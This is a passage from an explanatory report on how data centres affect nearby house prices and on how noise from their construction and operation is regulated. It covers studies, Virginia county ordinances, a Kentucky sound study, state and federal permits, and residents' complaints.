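If prices rise by 7% near a new data centre and by 9% a few miles away, the estimated effect is −2 percentage points. Permanent differences between the two areas, such as an airport next to one of them, don't affect the estimate.

This method relies on house prices in the two areas changing in the same way without the data centre, which is hard to check. It also fails if the project affects the homes farther away, because the subtraction then removes part of the effect. Researchers must also choose one date to separate "before" from "after", although a data centre is developed over several years.

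### Higher prices near data centres in Northern Virginia

A 2025 study by Terry Clower and Keith Waters of George Mason University compared 2023 home sales in Fairfax, Loudoun and Prince William counties by distance from a data centre. It found that homes closer to a data centre sold for more. *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center*, an account by the university's own Schar School, reports that this held for houses, townhouses and flats.

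Their equation included 13 factors and accounted for 87% of the variation in prices, Davis reports in *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers*. That is a good fit, but an equation can predict prices well from size and neighbourhood and still be wrong about the effect of distance from a data centre. Waters attributed the result partly to good roads, reliable utilities, jobs and other things that attract both data centres and home buyers. Clower said that a housing shortage in the region might hide an effect, since buyers with few choices can't be selective.

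The distance method is also weak near the site, where the harm should be greatest, because few homes there come up for sale. The same research centre, the Center for Regional Analysis, had this problem with electrical substations. Its *Impact of Electric Substations on Home Sales Prices* (2025) covers 10,727 sales in Fairfax County, of which only 12 were within 300 feet of a substation. The estimated effect of distance therefore depends mainly on homes too far away to hear one.

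Great Oak, the estate beside Amazon's noisy data centres in Prince William County, has the same problem. Davis reports that its average sale price fell 7% in the year to June 2024 and rose 18% in the next, when the county's average hardly changed. But only seven homes sold in the first of those years, so a couple of large or shabby houses could have caused the 7% fall. An anonymous reader commented under the column that none of the 30 or so homes nearest the data centres had sold in three years. If that is right, the averages include none of the worst-affected homes. A grant from the data-centre company Stack Infrastructure partly paid for Davis's column.

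### Price changes after a data centre opens

In a Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, Liu (2026) used difference-in-differences to compare homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a data centre with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after the centre was completed. Liu made a separate comparison for each opening and then pooled them (a "stacked" design), so that homes near an older data centre aren't treated as unaffected comparisons for a newer one.

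The average effect on prices was close to zero, but mid-size and large purpose-built data centres lowered nearby prices by about 1.3 to 1.8%. Small data centres, typically ones that rent space to several companies, had no detectable effect. AI campuses are far closer to the larger, purpose-built ones, so the average is a poor guide to their effect.

A nationwide study found a much larger fall near "hyperscale" data centres, which big cloud and AI companies build for their own use. Nearby house prices fell by 6.8% after such a centre opened, and the effect faded beyond about 14 kilometres, according to The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). Other large data centres had little effect. The Close, a website for estate agents, names no authors and gives no margin of error, so this estimate deserves less weight than Liu's.

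The hum of a data centre and dust from its construction seldom travel 14 kilometres, so they do not easily explain price effects that far away. Traffic, new power lines or fear of further building might lower prices over a wider area. Hyperscale sites also tend to be on the rural edges of cities, where prices may already have been lagging.

If the 14-kilometre figure is right, however, Liu's estimate is too small. The comparison homes are 5 to 10 miles (8 to 16 kilometres) from the site, so most of them would have lost value too, and the estimate would measure only how much more the nearest homes had lost.

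Other studies found that data centres did not lower house prices, or raised them. According to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, Realtor.com found that sale prices rose about 1% in the first year after a large data centre was built, but the gain had disappeared by the second. The next data centres to open may affect prices differently, because more of them are in poorer and thinly populated areas.

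Van Tilburg compared homes within 3 kilometres of selected data centres in the Netherlands with homes 3 to 6 kilometres away. After development, prices rose 5.27% more in the nearer group. Van Tilburg suggests that Dutch planning rules, which decide where data centres may go, can prevent harm to neighbours. But Dutch data centres cluster in business districts where network cables meet, especially around Amsterdam, and demand for homes nearby may have been growing anyway.

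The consultancy Integra Realty Resources studied four large Indiana data centres for the developer Sabey, which wanted approval for a campus near Indianapolis. Homes within 1.5 miles gained 42% in value between 2021 and 2026, compared with 41% in the surrounding markets. But the county figures in Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* show that this similarity depends on one site. Near Amazon's New Carlisle campus, homes gained 49%, compared with 32% across the county. In the other three counties, homes near the data centre gained less than the county average, by 1%, 6% and 9%.

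Amazon kept expanding the New Carlisle campus during those years, and some buyers may have hoped to sell to the next developer, so the price rise does not show that they liked living there. Land can become more valuable even as the house on it becomes a worse place to live. GlobeSt's *Data Centers Muscle In on Developers Turf* (2026) describes one tract with rights for 250 homes that went to a data-centre developer instead for $31 million, or $124,000 per planned home.

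### Whole counties

Studies of whole counties mostly find that data centres raise house prices. The most ambitious is *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), first published in May as a working paper. It measures how house prices changed in about 2,000 American counties between 1995 and four later dates, the last in 2020.

Because companies choose promising counties, the study used a "shift-share" design, which replaces actual data-centre growth with growth predicted from older facts about each county and from growth abroad. One prediction multiplied a county's closeness to long-distance fibre-optic cables by the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The other multiplied its 1980 share of the country's urban college graduates by growth in the rest of the world. Events in an American county after 1995 could not have affected either prediction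 much.

House prices rose by an extra 18 percentage points between 1995 and 2020 when a county's cumulative data-centre revenue grew by a factor of about 2.7. Comparing only counties in the same state reduced this to 14 points. In a simpler version of the analysis, having any data centre added 77 points, while prices in the average county rose 109%. That would leave homes in a data-centre county over a third more expensive than in an average one.

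An effect that big is hard to believe. Counties with many urban graduates in 1980 include the areas around Boston, Seattle and San Francisco, where prices soared for other reasons. The estimates also follow the national housing cycle, at 24 points for the period ending in 2005, during the boom, and 8 points for the one ending in 2010, after the crash. They may therefore partly reflect price growth in expensive cities.

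In a revised version of the paper, Alvarez and colleagues replaced the measure based on graduates with one based on the terrain along possible cable routes and the places where a data centre can connect to the cables. The new measure does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion of data centres, which makes the results more credible. They still found sustained increases in house prices, and also in water withdrawals by public utilities. Electricity prices rose later.

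Dany Bahar and Greg Wright of the Brookings Institution study compared places that received a large data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Both had attracted a developer, so they should be more alike than counties picked at random. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that home prices rose by 2 to 5% and wages did not change. The comparison relies on only 52 cancelled projects, and companies may have dropped some because local economic or political conditions had worsened. Brookings is an American think tank that receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

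A typical county in that study gained only 100 to 200 jobs, too few to lift prices by several percent in most housing markets. Tax revenue may explain more of the increase, because buyers will pay more for a home where the schools are well funded. According to Redfin, a property website, Loudoun County's revenue per resident from taxes on equipment and other movable property grew by 639% in 15 years, compared with 91% in neighbouring Fairfax. Data centre developers also outbid homebuilders for land, so fewer homes get built, which raises prices but benefits only existing owners.

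### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where and when each study looked.

| Study | Area | Homes compared | Event | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | Northern Virginia, 2023 sales | All sales, by distance | None | Higher nearer to data centres |
| Liu | Virginia and Texas | Within 1.5 miles, and 5–10 miles away | Completion | About zero; −1.3 to −1.8% near larger sites |
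| Hyperscale study in The Close | United States | Nearby homes, with the effect fading beyond 14 km | Opening | −6.8% |
| June 2026 paper in The Close | United States | Affected communities and others | Announcement and construction | Slower growth |
| Realtor.com | United States | Neighbourhoods with and without a new large site | Opening | +1% in year one, none by year two |
| Integra | Four Indiana counties | Within 1.5 miles, and the wider market | None; growth from 2021 to 2026 | 42% near, 41% overall |
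| van Tilburg | Netherlands | Within 3 km, and 3–6 km away | Development | +5.27% |
| Alvarez and colleagues | US counties | Whole counties | Revenue growth from 1995 | +18 points by 2020 |
| Brookings | US labour markets | Built and cancelled projects | Opening of first large site | +2 to 5% |

A county can gain overall while the streets nearest a data centre lose, because the gains spread further than the noise. Even the area within 1.5 miles of a site is large compared with the area that a hum or dust cloud reaches. Only a thirty-sixth of it lies within a quarter of a mile. If homes were evenly spread, and those within a quarter of a mile lost 10% of their value while the rest lost nothing, the average loss within 1.5 miles would be about 0.3%. That is too small to distinguish from zero in Liu's average. An average loss of 1.3 to 1.8% within 1.5 miles could therefore mean a much bigger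 loss on the nearest streets.

The date a study treats as the event can even reverse its result. Suppose a $400,000 house falls to $388,000 when construction starts and recovers to $394,000 once the data centre opens. A study that compared prices after the opening with prices during construction would report a rise of 1.5%, although the house would still be worth 1.5% less than before construction.

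### Construction or operation?

None of these studies estimates the costs of construction and operation separately for the same homes. The June 2026 working paper comes closest. It looked at announcements and construction, and found slower growth in house prices in the affected communities, as well as higher electricity use and electricity prices. It is probably *When data centers arrive*, by Mingming Ao and colleagues, which Ma (2026) lists among studies of local effects in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*. If prices weaken before a data centre opens, Liu and others who date the effect from completion have missed part of the loss.

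Alvarez and colleagues found that construction had its strongest effects early, but these effects were on jobs. The estimated gain in construction employment was about ten times as large from 1995 to 2005 as from 1995 to 2015 or 1995 to 2020. These periods do not correspond to stages of any one project. The paper also measures data centres by their revenue, which they earn only once they are running.

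The small first-year price gain that Realtor.com found might be left over from the building boom. MPA's *Could data centers harm the US housing market?* notes that waves of data-centre projects tightened rental markets by bringing in temporary workers, and drew electricians and contractors away from housebuilding. Both changes would raise the price of existing homes during construction, and could hide the effect of noise and dust on prices in the streets beside the site.

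A better test would track the prices of the same homes through the announcement, the start of construction and the opening, ideally at a site with a single building, where the phases don't overlap.

### A street of twenty homes

Imagine a street of twenty homes beside a new data centre, each worth $400,000, a little below the median for counties with ten or more data centres. Suppose that the county's prices rise by 3% because of the project, which is within the range that Bahar and Wright found. Every home in the county gains $12,000. The homes on the street also lose something for being next door. If the homes farther away that researchers use for comparison share in the county's gain, the two effects can simply be added:

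| Loss from being close | Loss per home | Net change per home | Net change for the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, about Liu's estimate for larger sites | $6,000 | +$6,000 | +$120,000 |
| 6.8%, the hyperscale estimate | $27,200 | −$15,200 | −$304,000 |
| 10%, assumed for the nearest homes | $40,000 | −$28,000 | −$560,000 |

In the first row, owners on the street gain half as much as other owners in the county, and in the other two rows they lose money. If the county has 50,000 other homes, those homes gain $600 million in total, so even the worst outcome for the street would not be visible in the county's average.

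An owner who doesn't sell gets no cash from the rise in county house prices and may pay more property tax because of it. An owner who has to sell during construction might do worse than any result in the table.

### What prices miss

Renters don't benefit when homes become more valuable. Where prices rise across a county, rents are likely to follow, so tenants miles from any data centre may pay more. Liu found that rents close to larger data centres fell by about as much as prices. Rents reflect current conditions, so this suggests that these places are less pleasant to live in now, whereas a fall in prices alone could reflect worries about the future. Lower rent gives new tenants some compensation, but it helps existing tenants less because they may have to wait for their lease to end or pay to move.

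Owners can also be stuck because selling is expensive. In the United States, fees often come to 5% or more of a house's price, or $20,000 on a $400,000 home. A family whose home has lost $6,000 in value would pay more than that to sell it, so it may stay and put up with a good deal of lost sleep. Price data leave out homes that don't sell, and the price of a home that does sell depends on the buyer, who may be the person least bothered by noise. The discount could therefore greatly understate the harm to a resident kept awake by a faint 55-hertz tone.

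House prices also reflect only the costs that buyers notice. Someone who views a house on a weekday afternoon won't know how it sounds at 3 a.m., and fine particles from gas turbines are invisible. When Cork and Dominici modelled exposure to these particles from the Vantage site in Virginia, most of it was among people living some distance away. Comparing the prices of near and distant homes would miss most of that harm, because people in both breathe the exhaust.

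The same nuisance also takes fewer dollars off house prices in poorer places. A 1.5% loss is about $6,500 on a home worth $431,750 but only $2,600 on one worth $174,500, though the hum may be just as loud in both homes. If developers keep moving to poorer and less populated counties, dollar losses could shrink even as more people lose sleep.

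## Rules and impact studies before approval

Preventing noise and pollution before a data centre opens is far cheaper than dealing with them afterwards. In the United States, most decisions are local. A county or city decides where a data centre may stand and how much noise may reach nearby homes, while state agencies usually issue air pollution and water permits. The rules for construction are very different from those for operation.

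### Limits for builders and limits for operators

American noise ordinances usually restrict construction to set hours, often from 7 a.m. until the evening. During those hours, crews are either exempt from decibel limits or have much higher limits than everyone else.

Montgomery County, Maryland, limits noise from both construction and other sources in one law. Its *Noise control ordinance* defines construction as "temporary activities directly associated with site preparation" and other building work. Between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, builders may produce up to 75 dB(A), or 85 if the county has approved a noise suppression plan. For other sources, the county's code, published by American Legal Publishing, allows 65 dB(A) at homes by day and 55 at night, and 5 dB less if the sound has a prominent tone. A data centre whose fans produce such a tone would therefore be limited to 50 dB(A)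 at homes at night.

Northern Virginia's limits of 55 or 60 dB(A) at homes apply mainly to operating plants. Fairfax County divides noise into prohibited activities, excepted activities, and everything else. Prince William County exempted commercial cooling equipment from its night-time limit until February 2023, according to its *Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group*. The Great Oak residents who complained in May 2022 therefore had no night-time limit to rely on.

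Many places set no decibel limit on noise. In the opinion column *The thousand-dollar line*, Turner (2026) counted 73 noise rules in Virginia that could apply to a data centre, and 40 of them had no such limit. Most rules depend on whether a sound is plainly audible inside a neighbour's house. That test works for a car stereo, but it is much harder to apply to a faint hum that one person in the household can hear and another can't.

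Typical ordinances allow both a building site that produces 65 dB(A) at a house for ten daytime hours and a finished data centre that produces a constant 50 dB(A) there. The day-night level is about 61 dB for the site and about 56 dB for the data centre, but only the data centre makes noise at night.

Builders get an exemption because they could seldom meet the noise limits set for operators. The four earthmovers in the earlier example average 63.6 dB(A) at 500 feet, above Prince William's daytime limit of 60, and crews often work much closer to homes. The exemption is easier to defend for one building that takes 18 months than for a campus that takes ten years.

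### British and Australian methods

Regulators in Britain and New South Wales assess construction too, but with a different method from the one they use for permanent plant.

The British standard for construction noise, BS 5228, includes widely used thresholds. Near homes in quiet surroundings, they are 65 dB(A) during the working day, 55 in the evening and 45 at night. Noise above a threshold may be a significant effect. For permanent plant, consultants use BS 4142. They add a penalty of up to 6 dB to the plant's noise level if the noise has a tone, then subtract the background level, the L90. A difference of about 5 dB suggests an adverse impact and about 10 dB a significant one, depending on the context.

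Under these methods, the 65 dB(A) building site would be right at the daytime threshold. If the 50 dB(A) plant had a clearly audible tone, a consultant might add 4 dB. Against a night-time background of 35 dB(A), the result would be

50 + 4 − 35 = 19 dB

That is well into the range for a significant adverse impact, so a British planner would have more reason to worry about the quieter of the two.

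New South Wales assesses noise from both construction and operation against the background level. In normal working hours, contractors must take all reasonable steps to reduce construction noise that is more than 10 dB above the background. The margin for permanent plant is 5 dB above the background for each part of the day. On a street with a background of 42 dB(A) by day and 33 dB(A) at night, construction could reach 52 dB(A) by day before contractors had to take those steps, and the plant could reach 38 dB(A) at night.

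Noise limits set relative to the background level can loosen as a campus grows. If the limit is 5 dB above background and the first building raises the background from 33 to 36 dB(A), the second could be allowed 41 dB(A) instead of 38. New South Wales therefore also caps the total industrial noise in an area.

### Prince William County's limits on low frequencies

Because dB(A) gives less weight to a low hum, some places in Virginia have begun to add other measures. According to a Prince William County review (2025), King George County added dB(C) to its ordinance in 2023, and the city of Manassas lowered its dB(A) limits by 5 dB and ended an exemption for commercial and industrial cooling equipment.

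Prince William went furthest, at least in its drafts. In January 2025, Prince William County (2025) proposed limits at homes of 52 dB(A) and 65 dB(C) by day, and 47 dB(A) and 60 dB(C) at night. The draft also limited the sound in each of nine octave bands. An octave band is a range of frequencies whose top is twice its bottom. For example, the band centred on 63 hertz covers roughly 44 to 88 hertz. A plant could therefore break the limits because of its hum, even if its overall sound level was modest.

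Nelson Acoustics' *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025) explains why the consultants thought the old rules were inadequate. A plant that produced a constant 55 dB(A), the county's night-time limit, would have a day-night level of about 62 dB. The firm's method adds a weekend penalty, and the ordinary formula gives 61.4. The firm raised the figure to 65 to allow for low frequencies and then estimated how many people would be highly annoyed:

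| Type of neighbourhood | Old limit, new plant | Old limit, long term | Proposed limits, new plant | Proposed limits, long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Suburban | 40% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Rural | 55% | 40% | 25% | 15% |

The estimates adapt methods developed mainly for transport noise, so the gap between the old and proposed limits is more reliable than any single percentage. Nelson Acoustics also warned that even a plant that met the proposed limits could be audible and draw complaints. Because a violation would be a crime, the firm set the limits at the edge of what is incompatible with suburban living.

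WTOP's *Prince William County supervisors expedite vote on data center noise rules* (2025) reports that a commercial property association called the measurements in the draft rules too complex and wanted clear provisions for background noise, construction and existing buildings. A water company feared that the rules would restrict routine work on its network. In October 2025, the county board disbanded the residents' advisory group that had helped develop the draft. Three weeks later, it passed board member Kenny Boddye's version by five votes to two.

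The final ordinance took effect on 1 May 2026. It sets dB(C) limits for "steady tonal sound", which Prince William County's *Noise Violations* defines as a droning whine, hum, rumble or buzz from sources such as cooling units, transformers and backup generators. The county's code still includes the octave bands, but inspectors use them only to trace the source of a noise. Turner reports that the county raised all 18 of the consultants' values, nine for day and nine for night, by 6 dB and made them advisory.

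Nelson Acoustics compared its proposal with octave-band rules elsewhere. These are the night-time limits in two low bands, with Prince William's advisory values added:

| Place | 63 Hz band, dB | 125 Hz band, dB |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants' proposal | 55 | 50 |
| Warrenton, Virginia | 59 | 55 |
| Prince William, advisory | 61 | 56 |
| Illinois, strictest category | 61 | 55 |
| Oregon | 62 | 56 |
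| New Jersey | 71 | 61 |

The places in the table measure and average sound differently, so small differences between their limits mean little. Turner calls Prince William's standard the strictest in Virginia, but Warrenton's limits for these bands are slightly lower. New Jersey, where neighbours of the Vineland data centre complain of a hum, allows 16 dB more at 63 hertz than the consultants proposed.

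Boddye defends the change in *Boddye’s Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, arguing that octave-band tests are expensive, complex and open to challenge in court, so the county might have spent its time on litigation. That is a reasonable worry, although the other places in the table have octave-band rules. Turner quotes an email in which a county official gave a different reason, writing that data-centre representatives understood the ordinance would not affect their business but were concerned about the message it sent.

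Even the consultants' stricter draft would have left some complaints unresolved. The 55-hertz tone at Great Oak averaged about 51 dB outdoors, below the proposed 55 dB limit for its band. Inspectors would also have had to separate the data centre's sound from the background, using the formula

Source = 10 log₁₀(10^(total/10) − 10^)

If the total noise level is 58 dB and the background is 54 dB, the source contributes 55.8 dB. Under the draft, inspectors could enforce the limit only if the total was more than 3 dB above the background. At Great Oak, the data centre appeared to add only 2 to 4 dB to the traffic's dB(C) level, so a violation could have been enforceable one night but not the next.

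Loudoun County considered limits on tonal noise in 2016. According to Turner, county staff estimated that the software and training would cost $1,000, but warned that such rules might put Loudoun at a disadvantage in attracting data centres. The county decided against them. It is now drafting new noise policies because its zoning rules do little to control some of the low-frequency sound that residents report, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026).

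### Zoning and setbacks

Zoning often matters more than the noise limit, because it determines how far homes are from the machines. Where a county allows data centres "by right", staff must approve any project that meets the written standards, without a public hearing or vote on that site.

Several Virginia counties wrote their rules for data centres when the facilities were smaller. JLARC found that Fairfax classed them as telecommunications facilities until 2021, and that Loudoun at first treated them as offices. The D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* reports that Loudoun allowed them by right in some zoning districts in 2014 and left out proposals for significant noise testing and large setbacks, the minimum distances from a boundary or a home. On one Fairfax site beside two townhouse complexes, the required setback was only 40 feet, though the developer planned a larger one.

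Elected officials can also override good rules. Prince William rezoned land for a data-centre project about 80 feet from a residential zone and next to a school. Loudoun's board approved a project that its planning staff had recommended rejecting.

The counties have since tightened their rules. Since March 2025, Loudoun has required a special exception, and therefore a board vote, for data centres in its industrial zones, according to Loudoun County's *Project Plan for Data Center Standards & Locations*. Prince William ended automatic approvals in September 2026, according to Lewis's *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

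New rules often exempt projects already proposed or approved. Loudoun County let some earlier applications continue under the old rules, and in September 2026 its board postponed a vote on a proposal that would have stopped 23 projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). In November the county paused approvals for a year (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Fairfax County's 2024 rules also exempt sites the county had already approved (Data Center Frontier, *Northern Virginia's Fairfax County Tightens Data Center Rules*).

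In July 2026, the planning commission in Chesapeake, Virginia, recommended raising a proposed setback from 500 feet to half a mile from existing homes, with noise limits of 60 dB by day and 55 at night, according to WHRO (2026). Sound that spreads out over hard ground is 14 dB quieter at half a mile than at 500 feet. In August, the city council ended by-right approval but postponed decisions on setbacks and noise (WVTF, *Chesapeake moves to restrict data center development, Virginia Beach presses pause*, 2026).

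Boring's *The Hum Next Door* estimates that a 400-foot equipment setback along one side of a 100-acre site takes up about 19 acres. A square site of that size is only about 2,090 feet across, so a half-mile setback from homes along one side would rule out the whole site. Developers with thousands of acres could still build, so a large setback might favour the biggest campuses.

A setback can't replace a noise limit. City of Linn Valley's *Will these facilities be noisy?* describes a draft ordinance in Kansas that would keep large data centres at least 1,000 feet from homes and limit noise at the nearest home to 55 dB(A) by day and 45 dB(A) at night. Cooling towers with 1,000 horsepower of fans would produce about 58 dB(A) at 1,000 feet. To meet the night limit, the owner would have to cut the noise by 13 dB or move the towers almost a mile from the nearest home.

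### The Raylan sound study

A sound study predicts whether a proposed plant will meet a noise limit. The *Raylan Data Center Noise Assessment Summary Report* (2026), which the consultancy ERM wrote for Justified DataPower, is a typical short example. The company plans three buildings at Hawesville, Kentucky, beside an aluminium smelter that is being demolished.

ERM modelled the noise from the chillers, ventilation units and transformers at all three buildings and from the site's emergency generators. Two of the buildings have their chillers and ventilation units on the roof, and the third has them on the ground. ERM used CadnaA, a commercial program based on the ISO 9613 standard, to calculate the noise level at four receptors, which represent the nearest homes. Two are in Hawesville and two are across the Ohio River in Indiana.

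Hawesville has no noise ordinance that applies to the project, and neither the county nor the state has one. ERM therefore used the Environmental Protection Agency's 1974 guideline of 55 dB Ldn, which a constant source reaches at 48.6 dB(A). Adding 6.4 dB to each prediction gives the day-night level:

| Receptor | Distance from nearest building | Predicted level, dB(A) | Day-night level, dB |
|---|---|---|---|
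| 4th Street, Indiana | 3,200 feet | 49 | 55.4 |
| Humbolt Street, Indiana | 4,200 feet | 47 | 53.4 |
| River Road, Hawesville | 4,400 feet | 46 | 52.4 |
| Southwire Plant Road, Hawesville | 5,700 feet | 45 | 51.4 |

ERM concluded that all four met the guideline, but the predicted level at 4th Street is 0.4 dB above it, unless the unrounded prediction was between 48.5 and 48.6 dB(A). That excess is too small to hear and far smaller than the standard's stated accuracy of about 3 dB, so the actual level could easily be above or below the guideline of 55.

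It is unclear whether the noise results include the generators. ERM labels the results "normal operation", when the generators would be off, but describes a model with the generators at full load. If the model did include them, everyday noise would be lower than the results show, and all four homes might be comfortably within the guideline.

The choice of guideline matters more than the rounding. Nelson Acoustics treats a day-night level above 50 dB as incompatible with rural living, and noise at all four homes would exceed that. The land north and west of the site is partly agricultural, so a rural standard could reasonably apply to some of them. ERM predicted low-frequency noise of up to 67 dB(C), which is below a recommended maximum of 70 but above Prince William's draft night limit of 60.

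ERM's report does not state how many chillers it modelled or how loud each one is, so residents can't check these assumptions. A single source of about 117 dB(A), equivalent to a hundred chillers of 97 dB(A) each, would produce all four levels in the results to within a decibel if its sound weakened only by spreading out. The real total would have to be somewhat higher, because air and soft ground also absorb sound. If the developer bought chillers that were 5 dB louder, the day-night level at 4th Street would be about 60 dB.

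### The same homes during construction

The Raylan study covers operation only. The construction formula can fill part of the gap. Suppose the same four earthmovers as before work ten hours a day at the nearest building, on hard ground:

| Receptor | Earthmoving, dB(A) while working | Earthmoving, day-night level | Operation, dB(A) | Operation, day-night level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th Street | 47.5 | 43.7 | 49 | 55.4 |
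| Humbolt Street | 45.1 | 41.3 | 47 | 53.4 |
| River Road | 44.7 | 40.9 | 46 | 52.4 |
| Southwire Plant Road | 42.5 | 38.7 | 45 | 51.4 |

While working, the four construction machines would be only 1 to 3 dB quieter than the finished plant. But their day-night levels would be about 12 dB lower, because the plant also runs in the evening and at night. Three buildings would need far more than four machines. Ten crews of four working at once would add 10 dB, raising the day-night level at 4th Street to 53.7 dB, still below the plant's.

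An impact pile driver would average about 58 dB(A) at 4th Street, 9 dB more than the cooling plant, and residents would probably notice it far more during the day. But ten hours of piling would give a day-night level of only 54 dB, and at this distance operation would probably be the larger source of noise over 24 hours. That might not hold for homes a few hundred feet away, because crews could work much closer to them than the cooling plant is. These are rough calculations with an assumed set of machines, and a proper construction study would also cover trucks, demolition and any night work.

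### Virginia's law on sound studies

In 2024 JLARC found that some Virginia localities did not know whether they could legally require studies like Raylan's, and it recommended that the state legislature explicitly give them that power. According to notes published by Prince William County (2025), an official explained at a June 2025 meeting that the county had no legal authority to require a noise model.

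Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. McGuireWoods' *2025 Data Center Policy Report* (2025) summarises the bill's terms. In 2026 the legislature passed nearly the same bill by 91 votes to 7 in the House and 21 to 18 in the Senate, according to Virginia LCV, a conservation group. Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, signed it.

The new law is stronger than JLARC's proposal in one way. JLARC wanted localities to be allowed to require sound studies, but the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) requires them to do so before approving certain large projects. The study must cover homes and schools within 500 feet of the property boundary. Localities may also ask about water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests.

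But the law has several gaps:

- It applies only to projects that need a rezoning, special exception or special use permit, so by-right projects escape it.
- It covers sites that expect to need at least 100 megawatts from an electric utility. A campus that ran entirely on its own gas turbines, probably one of the noisier kinds, would apparently not count.
- It exempts expansions of less than 100 megawatts at sites that already have approval, so a campus could grow in steps without a new study.
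- It does not set a noise limit or require a test after opening.

The 500-foot range is also short. Cooling towers with 1,000 horsepower of fans at the edge of a site would produce about 64 dB(A) at 500 feet and 55 dB(A) at almost 1,500 feet. Homes between those distances could receive noise above a county's night limit, but the state does not require the developer to study them. All four Raylan receptors would fall outside the 500-foot range.

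### Permits for building and permits for running

Most other permits also apply to either construction or operation. A contractor generally needs a stormwater permit, with a plan to keep mud on the site, to clear an acre or more. Filling a wetland or stream may require federal or state approval. Builders seldom need an air permit for dust or for exhaust from dozers and trucks. State rules usually require only reasonable precautions against dust, such as watering.

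Permits for a data centre's operation cover exhaust from generators and turbines, large water withdrawals, and wastewater from cooling. The federal Clean Air Act requires developers to get the air permit before they start building a significant new source of pollution, so residents can comment on the generators before the building that will depend on them exists.

In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to loosen this rule, which it had long interpreted as barring companies without a permit from building even the parts of a plant that emit nothing. In September it told Arizona regulators that a semiconductor company could start building such parts without waiting for its permit, and announced that it would change the national rules in 2026. Data centres could benefit greatly, because the computer halls emit nothing and the generators usually stand outside them.

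A regulator may find it harder to refuse a generator permit for a finished billion-dollar building than for an empty field. Neighbours could also have months of construction noise and dust before anyone asks for their views on the generators' exhaust. Supporters of early building argue that the developer builds at its own risk, since the state can still refuse the permit.

In January 2026, the EPA also changed its emission standards for new gas turbines, adding a separate category for temporary turbines, which may stay at a site for up to 24 months. A single building usually takes less time than that to construct, so a temporary turbine could supply power throughout construction and into operation. The 24-month limit is also twice the deadline Mississippi originally set at Southaven. A federal emission standard does not by itself exempt a turbine from permit requirements.

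### Making the predictions easier to check

Developers pay for most sound studies, as Justified DataPower did for Raylan's. These studies can still be accurate, but they depend on many assumptions by the consultant that readers cannot see, such as how loud the chillers are or how much sound the ground absorbs. Local officials may struggle to question these assumptions. JLARC found that Virginia's planning staff generally had enough expertise to review data centres, except on noise. A county could make the developer pay for a second consultant whom the county chooses, and publish the list of machines with their sound power levels.

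Developers often apply before choosing their equipment. A noise study may then assume typical chillers, and the company can later buy cheaper, louder ones. A county can prevent this by making the predicted noise level at each home a limit in the approval. The developer can then change the equipment as long as the total noise at each home stays within that limit.

Counties also tend to examine one project at a time. In November 2026 a Loudoun resident worried that three planned facilities would triple the noise, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun Supervisor Kristen Umstattd Discusses Noise Concerns Over Data Centers* (2026). Umstattd replied that each project needed its own examination. Three equal sources are only 4.8 dB louder than one, but that can be enough to break a limit. If each facility produced 52 dB(A) at a house, each would meet a limit of 55 dB(A) on its own, but together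 they would produce 56.8 dB(A). A limit on the combined level would prevent this, and each new study would have to include the facilities already running or approved.

Turner argues that the most useful change would be to measure the existing sound before anyone builds, which no Virginia locality requires. The measurement costs a few thousand dollars, and without it nobody can later show how much noise the data centre added. On a campus, the chance to measure the original sound ends early, because the first building may hum every night once it opens. Construction noise from the next building can also spoil daytime readings.

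Some places already require sound tests after a data centre opens. Chandler, Arizona, amended its zoning code in 2022 to require sound studies before construction and after opening. New South Wales made Microsoft test its SYD05 data centre within three months. Linn Valley's draft rules would let the city demand a test.

Such a test may come when a new data centre is almost empty, like the Georgia site that Epsilon Associates measured. Its fans would then be running slowly, so it could pass easily in its first spring and break its noise limit two summers later. A better condition would require one test soon after opening and another on a hot night when the computers are near full load, with the testing repeated for each building added to the campus.

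Conditions can also cover construction, which most sound studies leave out. A county could cap noise from night-time work, limit the hours for generator tests and require advance notice of concrete pours. Linn Valley's draft would also require a connection to the grid and ban generators as the main source of power. A rule like that would have barred DataOne from starting to serve a customer in Vineland from 62 "temporary" generators while it was still building the rest of the site.

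## Complaints, enforcement and lawsuits

Neighbours have little chance of getting a data centre moved once work on it has begun. They can still complain to the company, the police or the council and press for repairs. If that fails, they can sue.

### From complaint to repair

Some neighbours first have to work out where a noise is coming from. One resident of Loudoun County, Virginia, began hearing a hum early in 2023 and thought somebody was constantly doing lawn work, according to Chan (2023), in *Virginia's 'Data Center Alley' residents say an eerie hum is keeping them up at night*. Other residents eventually explained that it came from data centres.

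After a complaint, an inspector may measure the noise. If the reading is within the local limit, as nearly all of JLARC's were, the authorities have nothing to enforce and the company decides whether to reduce the noise. At Great Oak, residents complained in May 2022, and some were still dissatisfied in October 2024, after Amazon had replaced its fans.

Microsoft responded faster at its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, but neighbours still sued. Ostergaard and the Wades' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) includes an April 2026 comment about construction and operation noise that Amy Cimbalnik, who lives nearby, sent to the state's environmental regulator. She recalled two years of rhythmic banging from sunrise until past sunset, then about six months of quiet. In early February, she wrote, a new noise began, like the engine of a freight train parked nearby,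 and it continued day and night.

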